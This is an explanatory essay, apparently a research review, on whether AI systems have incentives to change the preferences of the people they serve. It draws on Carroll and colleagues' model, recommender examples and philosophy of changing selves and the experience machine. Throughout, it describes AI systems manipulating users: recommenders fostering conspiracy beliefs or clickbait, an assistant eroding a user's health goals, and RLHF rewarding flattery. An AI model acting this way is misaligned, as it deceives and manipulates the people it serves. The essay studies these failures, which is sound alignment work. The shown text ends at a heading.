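Researchers have disagreed about whether a short horizon makes a system safer. Krueger and colleagues, among others, favored short horizons. Other researchers found incentives to influence people's preferences even in systems that looked only one step ahead, or suggested that a longer horizon could remove some of these incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon.

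A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. Some kinds take many steps, such as teaching someone a difficult concept or slowly changing their values. If training scores a system over only five steps, the system cannot carry out a ten-step plan during training, so it cannot learn that the plan works. Extra steps also allow time for the gains from influence to make up for its initial losses, as in Bob's case. But a longer horizon can also make influence less attractive, because it includes long-term losses that a short horizon leaves out.

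All three effects can appear in a single case. In a worked example from the paper's appendix, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person earns −10 at each of the first two steps, while the person is still in their original state, then 9, 8, 7 and so on as the benefit wears off. With a horizon of one step, the system cannot change the person. At two to five steps it can, but doing nothing scores higher. Influence scores higher from six to fifteen steps, and doing nothing scores higher again from sixteen steps onward. A designer who tested this system only at horizons of three and twenty would find no incentive to influence the person and might wrongly conclude that the horizons in between were safe.

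#### Clickbait and the myopic recommender

Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to show that even a horizon of one step can create an influence incentive. A recommender can show a user either news or clickbait. A user who still trusts the recommender gives clickbait the higher immediate reward because the headline sounds exciting. The user is then disappointed and trusts the recommender less, which lowers later rewards. A recommender with a one-step horizon shows the clickbait anyway because those later rewards fall outside its horizon. Its best policy therefore changes the user, even though the change does not increase the reward it optimizes.

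A longer horizon helps here because the score then includes the loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that its tests succeeded. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar tradeoff between immediate revenue and keeping users engaged. It criticizes traditional bandit models for assuming that users stay forever, when dissatisfied users may leave and reduce future revenue.

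The system's behavior also depends on how it plans over the longer horizon. If it plans a session of fixed length, it shows news until the last step and then shows clickbait, because the loss of trust no longer counts. If it makes a new plan at every step and always looks at least two steps ahead, it keeps showing news because it never reaches the last step of its plan.

But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough for the system to learn to make people addicted. Carroll and colleagues present this as a hypothetical, and say it is still an open question whether recommenders in use have learned harmful long-term strategies like this. The theorem gives some reason for concern, because a loss of trust eventually lowers the score, while an addicted user may keep raising it for years.

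Users' planning horizons also matter. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who decides rationally whether to open an item but whose impulses determine how long they spend on it. It examines how much weight such a user must give to the future to align the algorithm with their own interests. A user with a short horizon won't pass up a tempting video tonight to get a better feed next month.

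#### Systems that only appear myopic

It can be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how much the user would watch during the whole session. Such a system looks myopic because it chooses only the next video, without planning later ones. But how much the user watches also depends on what the system recommends later, so its predictions reflect its own future behavior.

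Carroll and colleagues show what happens when a company repeatedly retrains such a system on new data. Each round measures how well the current policy does over the long run, then switches to the choices that did best. This is the same as policy improvement, a standard method in reinforcement learning. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the policy that a long-horizon learner would have found.

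This can happen with Bob's numbers if a recommender serves many people like him and picks each item by the total rating it predicts over three steps. At first it does nothing, apart from an occasional experiment. In the resulting data, influencing a natural Bob scores −190 over three steps, because the recommender then goes back to doing nothing, which an influenced Bob hates. But a Bob who is already influenced is better served by more conspiracy theories, so after the first retraining the recommender gives him those. Influencing a natural Bob is now followed by items he likes, so in the next round of data it scores 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing. After the second retraining, the recommender starts turning people into conspiracy theorists, even though it has never planned more than one item ahead.

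For real recommenders, accurate long-term predictions are hard to make, users and content keep changing, and companies often filter and reorder the results to add variety. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied how much these complications weaken the effect. They suggest treating the longest period covered by a recommender's metrics as its effective horizon, even if the recommender picks items one at a time.

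### Whether the person could simply be part of the world

A mathematician might object that the model is unnecessary. Designers could treat Bob's cognitive state as one more fact about the world, like the temperature of a room, and use an ordinary MDP with a single reward function that depends on that fact.

This is mathematically correct, and Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of it. For any objective a designer chooses for a DR-MDP, an ordinary MDP exists with the same best policies. In their construction, each state includes the whole history so far, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the objective's score for the complete history. For the real-time reward objective, the state needs to include only the person's current cognitive state.

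But the construction requires an objective and does not help anyone choose one. If the single reward function scores each step by Bob's cognitive state at the time, the designer has chosen real-time reward, and the system will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If the function scores steps in some other way, the designer has made a different choice about whose ratings count. Treating Bob's state as part of the world can hide this choice, because the result looks like an ordinary engineering problem with one reward function.

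The DR-MDP adds a way to write down ratings that real-time reward leaves out, such as natural Bob's opinion of what happens after he has changed. It does not make new kinds of behavior possible, so a designer who already knew the right objective would not need it.

### What "doing nothing" means for a real product

The definition of influence depends on a comparison with doing nothing, and it is often unclear what doing nothing would mean. A personal trainer app can stay silent, but a news feed has to show something, whether the newest posts, the most popular posts, or a blank page, and each would affect users differently. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing news as doing nothing because a site that ranks posts by votes would probably show news by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

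Which feed counts as influencing a user can depend on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose Bob's friends constantly post conspiracy theories, and a feed that showed him every post in chronological order would gradually lead him to believe them. If that feed is the baseline, a feed that hid the posts would be influencing him, because it would keep his views from changing. The chronological feed would be the one influencing him if the baseline were no feed at all.

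*Constructive Alignment* treats the comparison policy as an explicit choice and says that the right one depends on the cultural and developmental context. In some contexts, it may be minimal intervention. The proposal measures the distance between the preferences expected under the system and those expected under the comparison policy, then limits both the total distance over time and the change in any one step. This allows some influence, but the limits have little meaning until someone chooses a comparison policy.

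Carroll and colleagues reply that the idea of doing nothing is still useful for theory, and that other researchers have found ways to approximate it. They add that designers should be more cautious about influence where doing nothing is especially hard to define. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't give a company a way to measure how much its feed has changed people.

The objection weakens the argument about incentives less. In Bob's case, the comparison policy does not change the real-time reward of any course of action. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30, whichever of them a designer calls "doing nothing". The comparison policy determines only whether the resulting change in Bob counts as influence.

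## Which version of the person should judge the AI

After choosing a comparison policy, a designer must still decide which version of the person should give the ratings. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, each written as an objective for the system. Most of them add up ratings step by step, as real-time reward does, and differ only in which of the person's cognitive states the ratings come from. In the table, R is the rating that a person in the state shown would give to step *t*. The person's state is θ<sub>0</sub> at the start, θ<sub>t</sub> at step *t*, and θ<sub>H</sub> at the end.

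| Objective | What the system maximizes | Reason for choosing it | Case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The sum of R<sub>θ<sub>t</sub></sub>, the ratings the person gives at the time | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist once three steps count |
| Final reward | The sum of R<sub>θ<sub>H</sub></sub>, the ratings the person at the end gives to every step | People judge better in hindsight | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist even if only one step counts |
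| Initial reward | The sum of R<sub>θ<sub>0</sub></sub>, the ratings the person at the start gives to every step | If later preferences never count, the system seems to have no reason to change them | A man who wanted to be a poet has to remain one after he comes to hate it |
| Natural-shift reward | The sum of an average of R<sub>θ</sub>, in which each state θ has the probability it would have had at step *t* without the system | Preferences can develop, but the system cannot choose how | The same man, who would have kept his ambition without the system |
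| Constrained real-time reward | The sum of R<sub>θ<sub>t</sub></sub>, using only policies that leave the natural shift exactly as it was | People's current ratings count, and influence is forbidden | A therapy chatbot that helps someone change breaks the rule |
| Myopic reward | R<sub>θ<sub>t</sub></sub> for the current step alone | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to change anyone | A recommender shows clickbait and loses the user's trust |
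| Privileged reward | The sum of R<sub>θ*</sub>, where θ* is a state the designer considers the right one | One point of view may really be correct | Designers have no general way to find it |
| ParetoUD | No single sum; the policy must be at least as good as doing nothing for every version of the person | No version of the person loses by their own standard | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

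Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of these objectives either can reward influence that people may not want or is too cautious for many uses.

### The person at the end

People often judge better in hindsight. Someone who has finished a painful course of physiotherapy knows both how hard it was and what it achieved, and final reward relies entirely on that later judgment. But the system can change the person's preferences before then, and so influence how they judge it.

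With real-time reward, influencing Bob was worthwhile only over three or more steps, because the system first had to make up for natural Bob's rating of −100. With final reward, one step is enough. The system shows Bob a conspiracy theory, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates the system's action at 100, whereas doing nothing would have earned 10. The best policy would be the same even if natural Bob rated the influencing action at −1,000,000, because Bob no longer holds that view by the end.

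Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to this objective because annotators judge a chatbot's answer after reading it. An answer can therefore earn a higher rating by flattering them or sounding authoritative. They admit that applying the idea of preference change to someone reading a single reply is a stretch. The comparison fits better if a user rates a whole conversation after it ends.

### The person at the start

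A developer using initial reward might learn a model of Alice's preferences in January and score her assistant by it all year. This works as Alice hoped, because the assistant gains nothing by soothing her worries.

Holding to the person's starting preferences can do harm when those preferences are bad. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system. Judged by those preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If a chance event returned him to his natural state, in which he dislikes them, the best policy would be to influence him to become a conspiracy theorist again.

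Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, adapting "value lock-in", which other writers use for the possibility that advanced AI will fix the values of a whole society. In a more realistic example, a therapy chatbot learns what a user wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

Lock-in can also prevent harmless discoveries. In the version of *Overcooked* where players come to enjoy whatever job they do, suppose a player cares only about delivering plates and about the score. While exploring the kitchen, the player notices they could easily drop an onion into a pot on the way back, which would help the score. But a single onion would shift half the weight of the player's job preference to onions, and the player might then deliver fewer plates. A robot that maximizes initial reward therefore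 has a reason to stop the player from delivering that onion.

Retraining the system on fresh ratings may not undo its influence on the person. If the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will say again that he wants conspiracy theories. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises the related possibility that an AI could act on a person's stated objective while gradually reducing their ability to revise it.

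#### The writer's curse

Initial reward can still lead an AI to change people, because getting what they most want may change them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with the "writer's curse", adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He has never pursued this ambition. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but once he lives as a poet, he will hate it.

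Under initial reward, the assistant's best policy is to make Derek a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as the assistant runs, because only the ambitious Derek's ratings count and he approves throughout. Once he is a poet, Derek would rate each step at −10, but the best policy would be the same if he rated each step at −10,000. An assistant that perfectly serves Derek's original ambition could therefore make him unhappy without limit.

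Under final reward, the best policy for Derek is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop encouraging him. Once he returns to his old ambition, he approves of all the poetry he hated at the time. Real-time reward goes badly for Bob, but under it the best policy is to leave Derek alone, because his misery would lower the score while it lasted.

Someone might defend initial reward on the grounds that Derek wanted poetry even if it made him less happy. Parfit discussed a similar theory of rationality, the present-aim theory, under which people should act on their present aims without giving special weight to their future ones. Carroll and colleagues consider it broadly equivalent to initial reward. But a person's present aims change over time. If Derek followed the present-aim theory, he could give up poetry on the day he came to hate it, whereas the assistant, following initial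 reward, would go on serving an aim he no longer had.

### Natural change, short horizons and ideal judges

Natural-shift reward is meant to allow for changes in a person's preferences without letting the system choose which preferences it is judged by. Suppose that, without the assistant, Alice would have a 70 percent chance of still wanting to diet in June. Natural-shift reward would score a June dinner as 0.7 times the rating she would give it if she wanted to diet, plus 0.3 times the rating she would give it if she did not. The assistant cannot change these weights through anything it tells her in the spring.

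This does not help Derek. Without the assistant he would have kept his ambition, so the ambitious Derek again supplies all the ratings and the assistant again makes him a poet. Natural-shift reward also depends on people's natural development being good enough to judge by, which is a poor assumption about someone who is sinking into an addiction and wants help to get out.

Constrained real-time reward forbids influence outright, which protects both Bob and Derek. But it also stops the AI personal trainer from nudging Diana off her couch, and in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples the only option it leaves is to do nothing.

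A myopic system can do more than that, but it is prone to clickbait and has no incentive to help anyone recover. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories because he rates them highly today.

Privileged reward uses a single reward function that the designer believes to be right, whether or not the person ever has it. The function could be that of Firth's ideal observer, or it could reflect what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, as in a 2004 proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this objective if the designer chooses a reward function that leads to good behavior. But the designer cannot tell from the ratings which function to choose. Bob's and Diana's ratings are identical, yet many people would side with Bob as he was before the influence and with Diana as she is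 after it.

A designer could look instead at how a preference arose. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes "legitimate" changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI should take into account, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. A change might not be legitimate if, for example, the person had not thought about all the information in front of them. But according to the paper, it is difficult to tell why an individual changed, even from choices recorded over time, because the record does not include the person's reasons.

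### A policy that no version of the person would reject

ParetoUD avoids choosing a judge. It considers every version of the person that some policy could bring about, and asks how each would compare the system's policy with doing nothing. If none of them rates the policy lower, Carroll and colleagues call it *unambiguously desirable*, which is the "UD" in the name. In symbols, the condition is

EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>noop</sub>) for every reachable θ,

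where π is the system's policy, π<sub>noop</sub> is the policy of always doing nothing, and EU<sub>θ</sub> is the total rating that a person in state θ would be expected to give. Among the policies that meet this condition, the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient. This means that no other such policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the rest.

In an example where this works well, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and would prefer whichever career Taylor entered. No policy is best for every version of Taylor, but all of them agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The system can therefore encourage either career.

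Under ParetoUD, each version of a person compares two policies using their own rating scale, so the scales don't have to match. Real-time reward requires a shared scale because it adds natural Bob's −100 to influenced Bob's 100 as if their points were worth the same.

Philosophers have proposed similar tests for nudges. As Carroll and colleagues report, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterward. As with final reward, a nudge can pass this test by changing the preferences people use to judge it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew therefore proposed that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues' condition extends that idea to systems that act many times.

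The drawback is that this test may allow very little. In Bob's case it allows only doing nothing, because any conspiracy theory at any time would lower natural Bob's total. For the same reason, the trainer may not nudge Diana.

Even a version of a person that will never exist can block a policy. If some policy could turn Alice into someone who resents all advice about food, that possible Alice can veto the advice the real Alice asked for. A system with more ways to change people could produce more such versions, and so face more vetoes. Carroll and colleagues say that if no action is unambiguously good, designers should perhaps reconsider whether to build the system at all. Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran object in *Constructive Alignment* that the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations, and that designers need further principles for judging preference change.

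The rule can also permit influence that seems harmful. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. By making him anxious about dehydration, the system can get him to aim for three, so that he drinks two. The original Charlie would rate this outcome 0, up from −1. The anxious Charlie, who worries and still misses his target, rates it −5.

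This policy still passes, and Carroll and colleagues mark it as hard to assess. Even the anxious Charlie would rather drink two units than one. He is equally anxious in both outcomes he compares, so his anxiety does not count against the policy. The comparison does not cover whether he would rather not have become anxious.

### Giving weight to past, present and future selves

Philosophers have studied the same problem in decisions that people make for themselves. Parfit doubted that anyone could in practice evaluate a life from outside time, because every evaluation comes from some particular moment. In "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006), Krister Bykvist argued that people should consider who they might become and how each of those future selves would evaluate the life they were then living, rather than decide from the standpoint of one moment alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that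 this assumes we can trust our future selves' judgments, which is doubtful if someone has manipulated those selves.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, develops a rule for such decisions. He had struggled for years over whether to adopt a child, partly because he thought becoming a parent might change his values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he explains that he approached the decision by treating himself as a collective of selves with different values. The present self decides for all of them, much as a chief executive decides for a company.

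The present self relies on its own beliefs about what will happen, because good current beliefs already take account of what the person has learned. But it cannot rely only on its own values. For each way the person's life might go, it averages the values that the person's selves in that life would place on it:

U = α<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>U<sub>2</sub> + … + α<sub>n</sub>U<sub>n</sub>

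Here U<sub>1</sub> to U<sub>n</sub> are the values that the selves at different times place on that life, and the weights α<sub>1</sub> to α<sub>n</sub> add up to 1. The person should choose the option with the highest expected value of U.

In one of Pettigrew's cases, Aneri chooses between joining the police and working as a conservation officer. The conservation job suits her present values better. But police work would probably lead her to value conformity more, and it would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that she would value the conservation job at 8 both now and later, and police work at 4 now but 9 once she was used to it. If her present and future selves have equal weight, police work scores 6.5 and conservation scores 8. Police work scores higher only if her future self has more than 80 percent of the weight.

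#### Why being glad afterward is not enough

Pettigrew uses the rule to criticize a common form of reasoning, "I'll be glad I did it." In one example, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the child will face no such risk. Either way, she will love the child she has and be glad she did not have a different one.

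She would be glad later whichever she chose, so her later gladness is no reason to prefer either choice. According to Pettigrew, she should wait because her present self strongly prefers to, and her future self would be equally happy either way. This is also a reason to doubt final reward, which gives no weight to the present self. Alice's later approval of her diet does not show that her assistant was right to ignore what she wanted when she asked for help.

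Pettigrew's rule handles regret in a similar way. Bykvist describes someone who will wish they had stayed single if they marry, and will wish they had married if they stay single. The rule compares how much the married self would value being married with how much the single self would value being single. It does not count what either self would think of the life they did not choose.

#### The problem of setting the weights

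Averaging the valuations of natural Bob and influenced Bob does not by itself protect him from being influenced. Suppose natural Bob has weight *w* and influenced Bob has weight 1 − *w*. Over three steps, natural Bob values constant conspiracy theories at −300 and influenced Bob values them at 300, so their average is 300 − 600*w*. Doing nothing scores 30, because Bob then stays natural. Influencing him therefore scores higher whenever natural Bob has less than 45 percent of the weight. If the three steps are weighted equally, natural Bob has only a third of the weight, which is below that threshold.

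Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves closely connected to the present one, for example by shared memories or values. He also suggests giving weight to past selves whose sacrifices benefit the present one. Weighting by connectedness might protect Bob, since becoming a conspiracy theorist would separate him from many of his present values. But it would also give less weight to the selves that result from changes people might welcome.

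Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical guidance because it hardly restricts the weights given to a person's different selves. In the published book, Fernando can bind himself to giving a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should bind himself. But the averaging rule supports either choice, depending on the weights, and the main reason for favoring Fernando's present self is that he is more closely connected to it.

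Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity later. If closeness determines how much weight each self gets, she should bind herself to buying the portraits. Burri thinks one could reasonably argue instead that her later self should get more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory could accommodate that, but only by adding a moral judgment that does not come from the averaging. Burri still recommends the book and doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

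The objection is more serious for AI because a developer would be setting weights for other people, whereas Pettigrew's decision-maker sets them for their own life. The developer would also need to know what those people might come to value. Pettigrew acknowledges that his rule can rank the same options differently depending on how finely someone describes them. He proposes describing them in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about.

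Carroll and colleagues add that if the weights change at every decision, even reasonable weights could lead to inconsistent plans. They also question whether weights and values are separate at all, since natural Bob's ratings already reflect what he thinks of a future as a happy conspiracy theorist.

### Preferences about one's own preferences

People can have preferences about their own preferences. Philosophers and economists call these second-order preferences, and some AI researchers call them meta-preferences. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. His friend Gail has the balance he admires, and he is sure that spending time with her would gradually make him more like her.

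People's preferences about their own preferences could help separate welcome influence from unwelcome influence. For recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues proposed that designers define a range of "safe shifts" in users' preferences, which could include changes that would happen without the system. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) criticizes this approach because some users like how a recommender changes them. It argues that a system can tell welcome shifts from unwelcome ones only by learning what users want their preferences to be.

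This might finally distinguish Bob from Diana. If someone asked them beforehand, Bob would presumably say he does not want to become a conspiracy theorist. Diana might say she would love to enjoy exercise, even though she is too tired to want a nudge. Charlie could object to becoming anxious. The DR-MDP cannot represent these answers directly, but Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it so that its reward functions can also rate changes in the person.

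#### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran use meta-preferences to restrict what a system may do. The system tries to maximize its estimate of the person's well-being over the whole course of events, but it may use only policies that satisfy certain constraints. Kanwal and Tran propose five:

- Inner coherence limits conflict between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and values.
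- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person may be, at the end, with what has happened.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the system may move the person's preferences away from where they would be under a comparison policy.
- Epistemic integrity requires that the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences do not, on average, become less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to keep more of the person's options open when it is less sure what they want.

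Kanwal and Tran call these meta-preferences, but they chose them on general grounds rather than taking them from any particular user. Their proposal therefore differs from asking Bob and Diana how they would like to change. They describe the list as one possible set.

The reflective endorsement constraint does not protect Alice, because the proposal measures endorsement by her preferences at the end, as final reward does. She is satisfied by then, so the assistant meets the constraint.

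Inner coherence might even count in the assistant's favor. Alice's taste for fast food conflicted with her commitment to health until she stopped caring much about health. Kanwal and Tran would prefer to resolve such conflicts by adjusting practical goals to fit deeper commitments. But the measures they suggest record only how much goals and commitments conflict, so they would give the same result whether Alice's appetite or her commitment had changed.

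Epistemic integrity would rule out soothing her by telling her that diet hardly matters. But if the assistant only kept her cheerful and changed the subject, her beliefs might stay as accurate as before. Preventing that would depend largely on bounded influence, and someone would have to choose a limit strict enough to stop the assistant but loose enough to let it help her eat better. Kanwal and Tran do not specify these limits. They also acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have developed without intervention is not enough when their existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

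#### Influence on second-order preferences

A person's second-order preferences, their wishes about what to want, can change like any other preference, and an AI can influence them. Carroll and colleagues describe the economist David George's view that most preference changes affect only what people want, not what they want to want. George argued that even when second-order preferences change, they can still serve as a standard, as long as they do not change in step with first-order preferences.

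A system that depends on the person's approval may have an incentive to cause that kind of joint change. If Alice came to love fast food but still wished she cared about her health, she would feel guilty, and her ratings would probably suffer. In Carroll and colleagues' story she eats without guilt, which suggests that the assistant has weakened that wish too. Making her later endorsement a constraint instead of part of the score would not remove the incentive. If the assistant could score higher by changing her diet in a way she would reject, it could also change her until she no longer rejected it.

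The designer could record Alice's second-order preferences at the start and judge the assistant by them throughout. The assistant could not alter that record, but it could hold her to an ideal she had outgrown. Giang wants to be slightly more frivolous, and after a year with Gail he might want to go further. A system bound by his original wish would then hold him back. But if the system followed his latest wish, it could lead him in small steps, each with his approval, to a life he would have refused at the start.

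## The experience machine and satisfaction with altered desires

Influenced Bob is happy with his conspiracy theories, and Alice eats her fast food without guilt. Whether something can have gone wrong in their lives without their feeling it depends on what makes a life good for the person living it. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes three kinds of theory. Hedonistic theories hold that the best life is the happiest one. Desire-fulfilment theories hold that it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them, and that others, such as being deceived or manipulated, are bad for them.

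An objective list theorist can say that manipulation harmed Alice. This is harder for hedonists and desire theorists, who judge harm by her feelings and her desires respectively, because the assistant has changed both.

### Nozick's machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment in *The Experience Machine* (1974). In it, neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two years. Inside, you believe everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you would plug in, and expects you would not.

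Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, sets out the argument like this:

1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. If hedonism were true, plugging in would be best for a person.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

Some hedonists reject the second premise, although it seems true because the machine can supply more pleasure than any ordinary life. Fred Feldman, for example, has proposed a version of hedonism in which a pleasure adds more to a life if the person is pleased about something true.

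Bramble thinks Nozick gives no argument for the first premise and expects readers to find it obvious once they picture the choice. Nozick does describe what a person in the tank would lack. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. Nozick calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". The machine also confines people to a world other people have made.

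Nozick then imagines further machines to supply what the first one lacks. A *transformation machine* would turn you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, as long as you were still you. He is sure that nobody would use it to become brave and kind and then enter the experience machine, so something must matter besides experiences and character. Perhaps people want to make a difference to the world, so he imagines a *result machine* that would produce any result you would have produced yourself. Nozick is disturbed that all these machines live people's lives for them.

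The transformation machine is the closest of the three to an AI that changes preferences, but it makes only the changes its user asks for, whereas Alice never asked to stop caring about her health.

### What surveys about the machine have found

Most people's refusal to plug in does not prove that contact with reality is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* presents the argument more cautiously, as an inference to the best explanation: most people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is valuable for its own sake. Researchers have tested whether people refuse as reliably as this argument assumes, and whether they refuse because they care about reality for its own sake.

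De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed Nozick's choice by asking undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place inside a machine, and to say whether they would like to leave. Some heard nothing about their life outside, while others heard that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison or millionaire artists in Monaco. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, most of them should want to leave this one. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 percent wanted to leave when they knew nothing about life outside, 13 percent when it was prison, and 50 percent when it was Monaco. De Brigard attributes these results to *status quo bias*, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are.

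Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave first-year marketing and philosophy students each one of seven scenarios. One was Nozick's own. Another was meant to reduce status quo bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had already spent half his time in a machine. Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with a pill that gives people pleasant experiences while they keep living in the real world.

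| Study | What participants had to decide | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Whether to plug into Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Weijers | Whether Boris should connect permanently | 55% |
| De Brigard | Whether to stay in the machine, knowing nothing about life outside | 46% |
| De Brigard | The same, when life outside is a prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | The same, when life outside is that of a rich artist | 50% |
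| Hindriks and Douven | Whether to plug into the machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Whether to take the pill | 53% |

De Brigard's groups had only 24 students each, so the 13 percent who chose prison were three people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that figure as the result of reversing the choice, without mentioning the prison, which makes the reversal's effect look far larger than it was.

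Status quo bias also explains only part of Weijers's result. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) breaks down the 40-point difference between Nozick's scenario and the one about Boris. Removing distractions from the wording accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and balancing the status quo for 12. Distractions affected about a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine. They gave reasons that the story rules out, such as the risk of a malfunction.

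Basil Smith, another critic of De Brigard, thinks that much of what looks like bias is a reasonable wish to keep particular people and places. Weijers tested part of this idea on Americans recruited online. In a cleaned-up version of Nozick's scenario, 42 percent of 140 people said that plugging in would be best for them. The figure was 68 percent among another 101 people, who read that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines. Weijers concludes that people matter more to us than reality does. But anyone who stays out of the machine to be with their actual friends, rather than more enjoyable copies, is choosing something real over something pleasant. So the result counts against Nozick's appeal to a deeper reality more than it supports hedonism.

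Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, also found that people who had felt depressed during the past week were more likely to accept. He tested many other traits without correcting for the number of comparisons, so this is only a lead for further research.

Bramble replies that Nozick's argument concerns what would be *best* for people, so Nozick can admit that a fear of electrodes or of change affects what they would choose. But the same fears could also distort people's judgment of what is best. Other philosophers have tried to avoid the problem by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, only one of which is real. When Richard Rowland ran a survey of this kind, more than 90 percent of people favored the real life, but he did not let them answer that the two were equally good. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*,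 add that people give up nothing by choosing reality in such a comparison, so they may pick it as they would any extra with no downside, without thinking that it makes the life better.

Surveys like these can show that irrelevant details change people's judgments, which is a good reason not to treat Nozick's case as a decisive refutation. They cannot establish what is good for people, even if every respondent agrees. We also learn little about Alice from them, because in nearly all of them the machine changes people's experiences but not their desires. The pill comes closest to her case, since it leaves people in the real world and changes how they feel about it, and about half of the participants said they would take it.

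### When the machine changes what people want

Desire-fulfilment theories seem to handle Nozick's machine well. Parfit imagines strongly wanting other people not to deceive him. If they do, his desire is unfulfilled, and this is bad for him even if he never finds out. Most people want real friends and real achievements, so the machine would leave them with many unfulfilled desires.

Nozick rejected this explanation in *The Examined Life* (1989), where he wrote that connection to reality matters "whether or not we desire it". Bramble defends him by pointing to the few people who say they would gladly plug in. A desire theorist has to accept that plugging in might be best for them, whereas most of us think they are making a mistake. *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017) asks whether a person who accepts the desire theory should even try to acquire a desire to plug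 in, since the machine would then give them what they wanted.

*The Desire Machine* (Forrester, 2024) replaces Nozick's tank with minor neurosurgery that makes a person want everything that actually happens. The patient then goes back to ordinary life, with real friends and true beliefs. Nothing frustrates them any more, but because they approve of everything, they lose all motivation to act and become lethargic. Hedonism implies that the operation is good for the patient because they feel wonderful. Desire theories imply the same because the patient's desires really are fulfilled, so desire theorists cannot make the objection they made to Nozick's machine. The desire machine is the extreme case of Russell's worry about systems that make preferences easier to satisfy.

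A desire theorist could try to judge the operation by the desires the patient had beforehand. But Forrester points out that almost every change of desire is bad by this standard. People who stop wanting something also stop trying to get it, so losing a desire nearly always makes it less likely to be satisfied. A child who wanted to be an astronaut should then never have stopped wanting it. If the theorist judges by the later desires instead, it makes sense to acquire desires that are easy to fulfil. It is better to want to do woodworking than to go to Mars, and best to want what is already happening, which leads directly to the machine. Designers who choose between initial reward and final reward face the same dilemma.

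#### Accepting the conclusion

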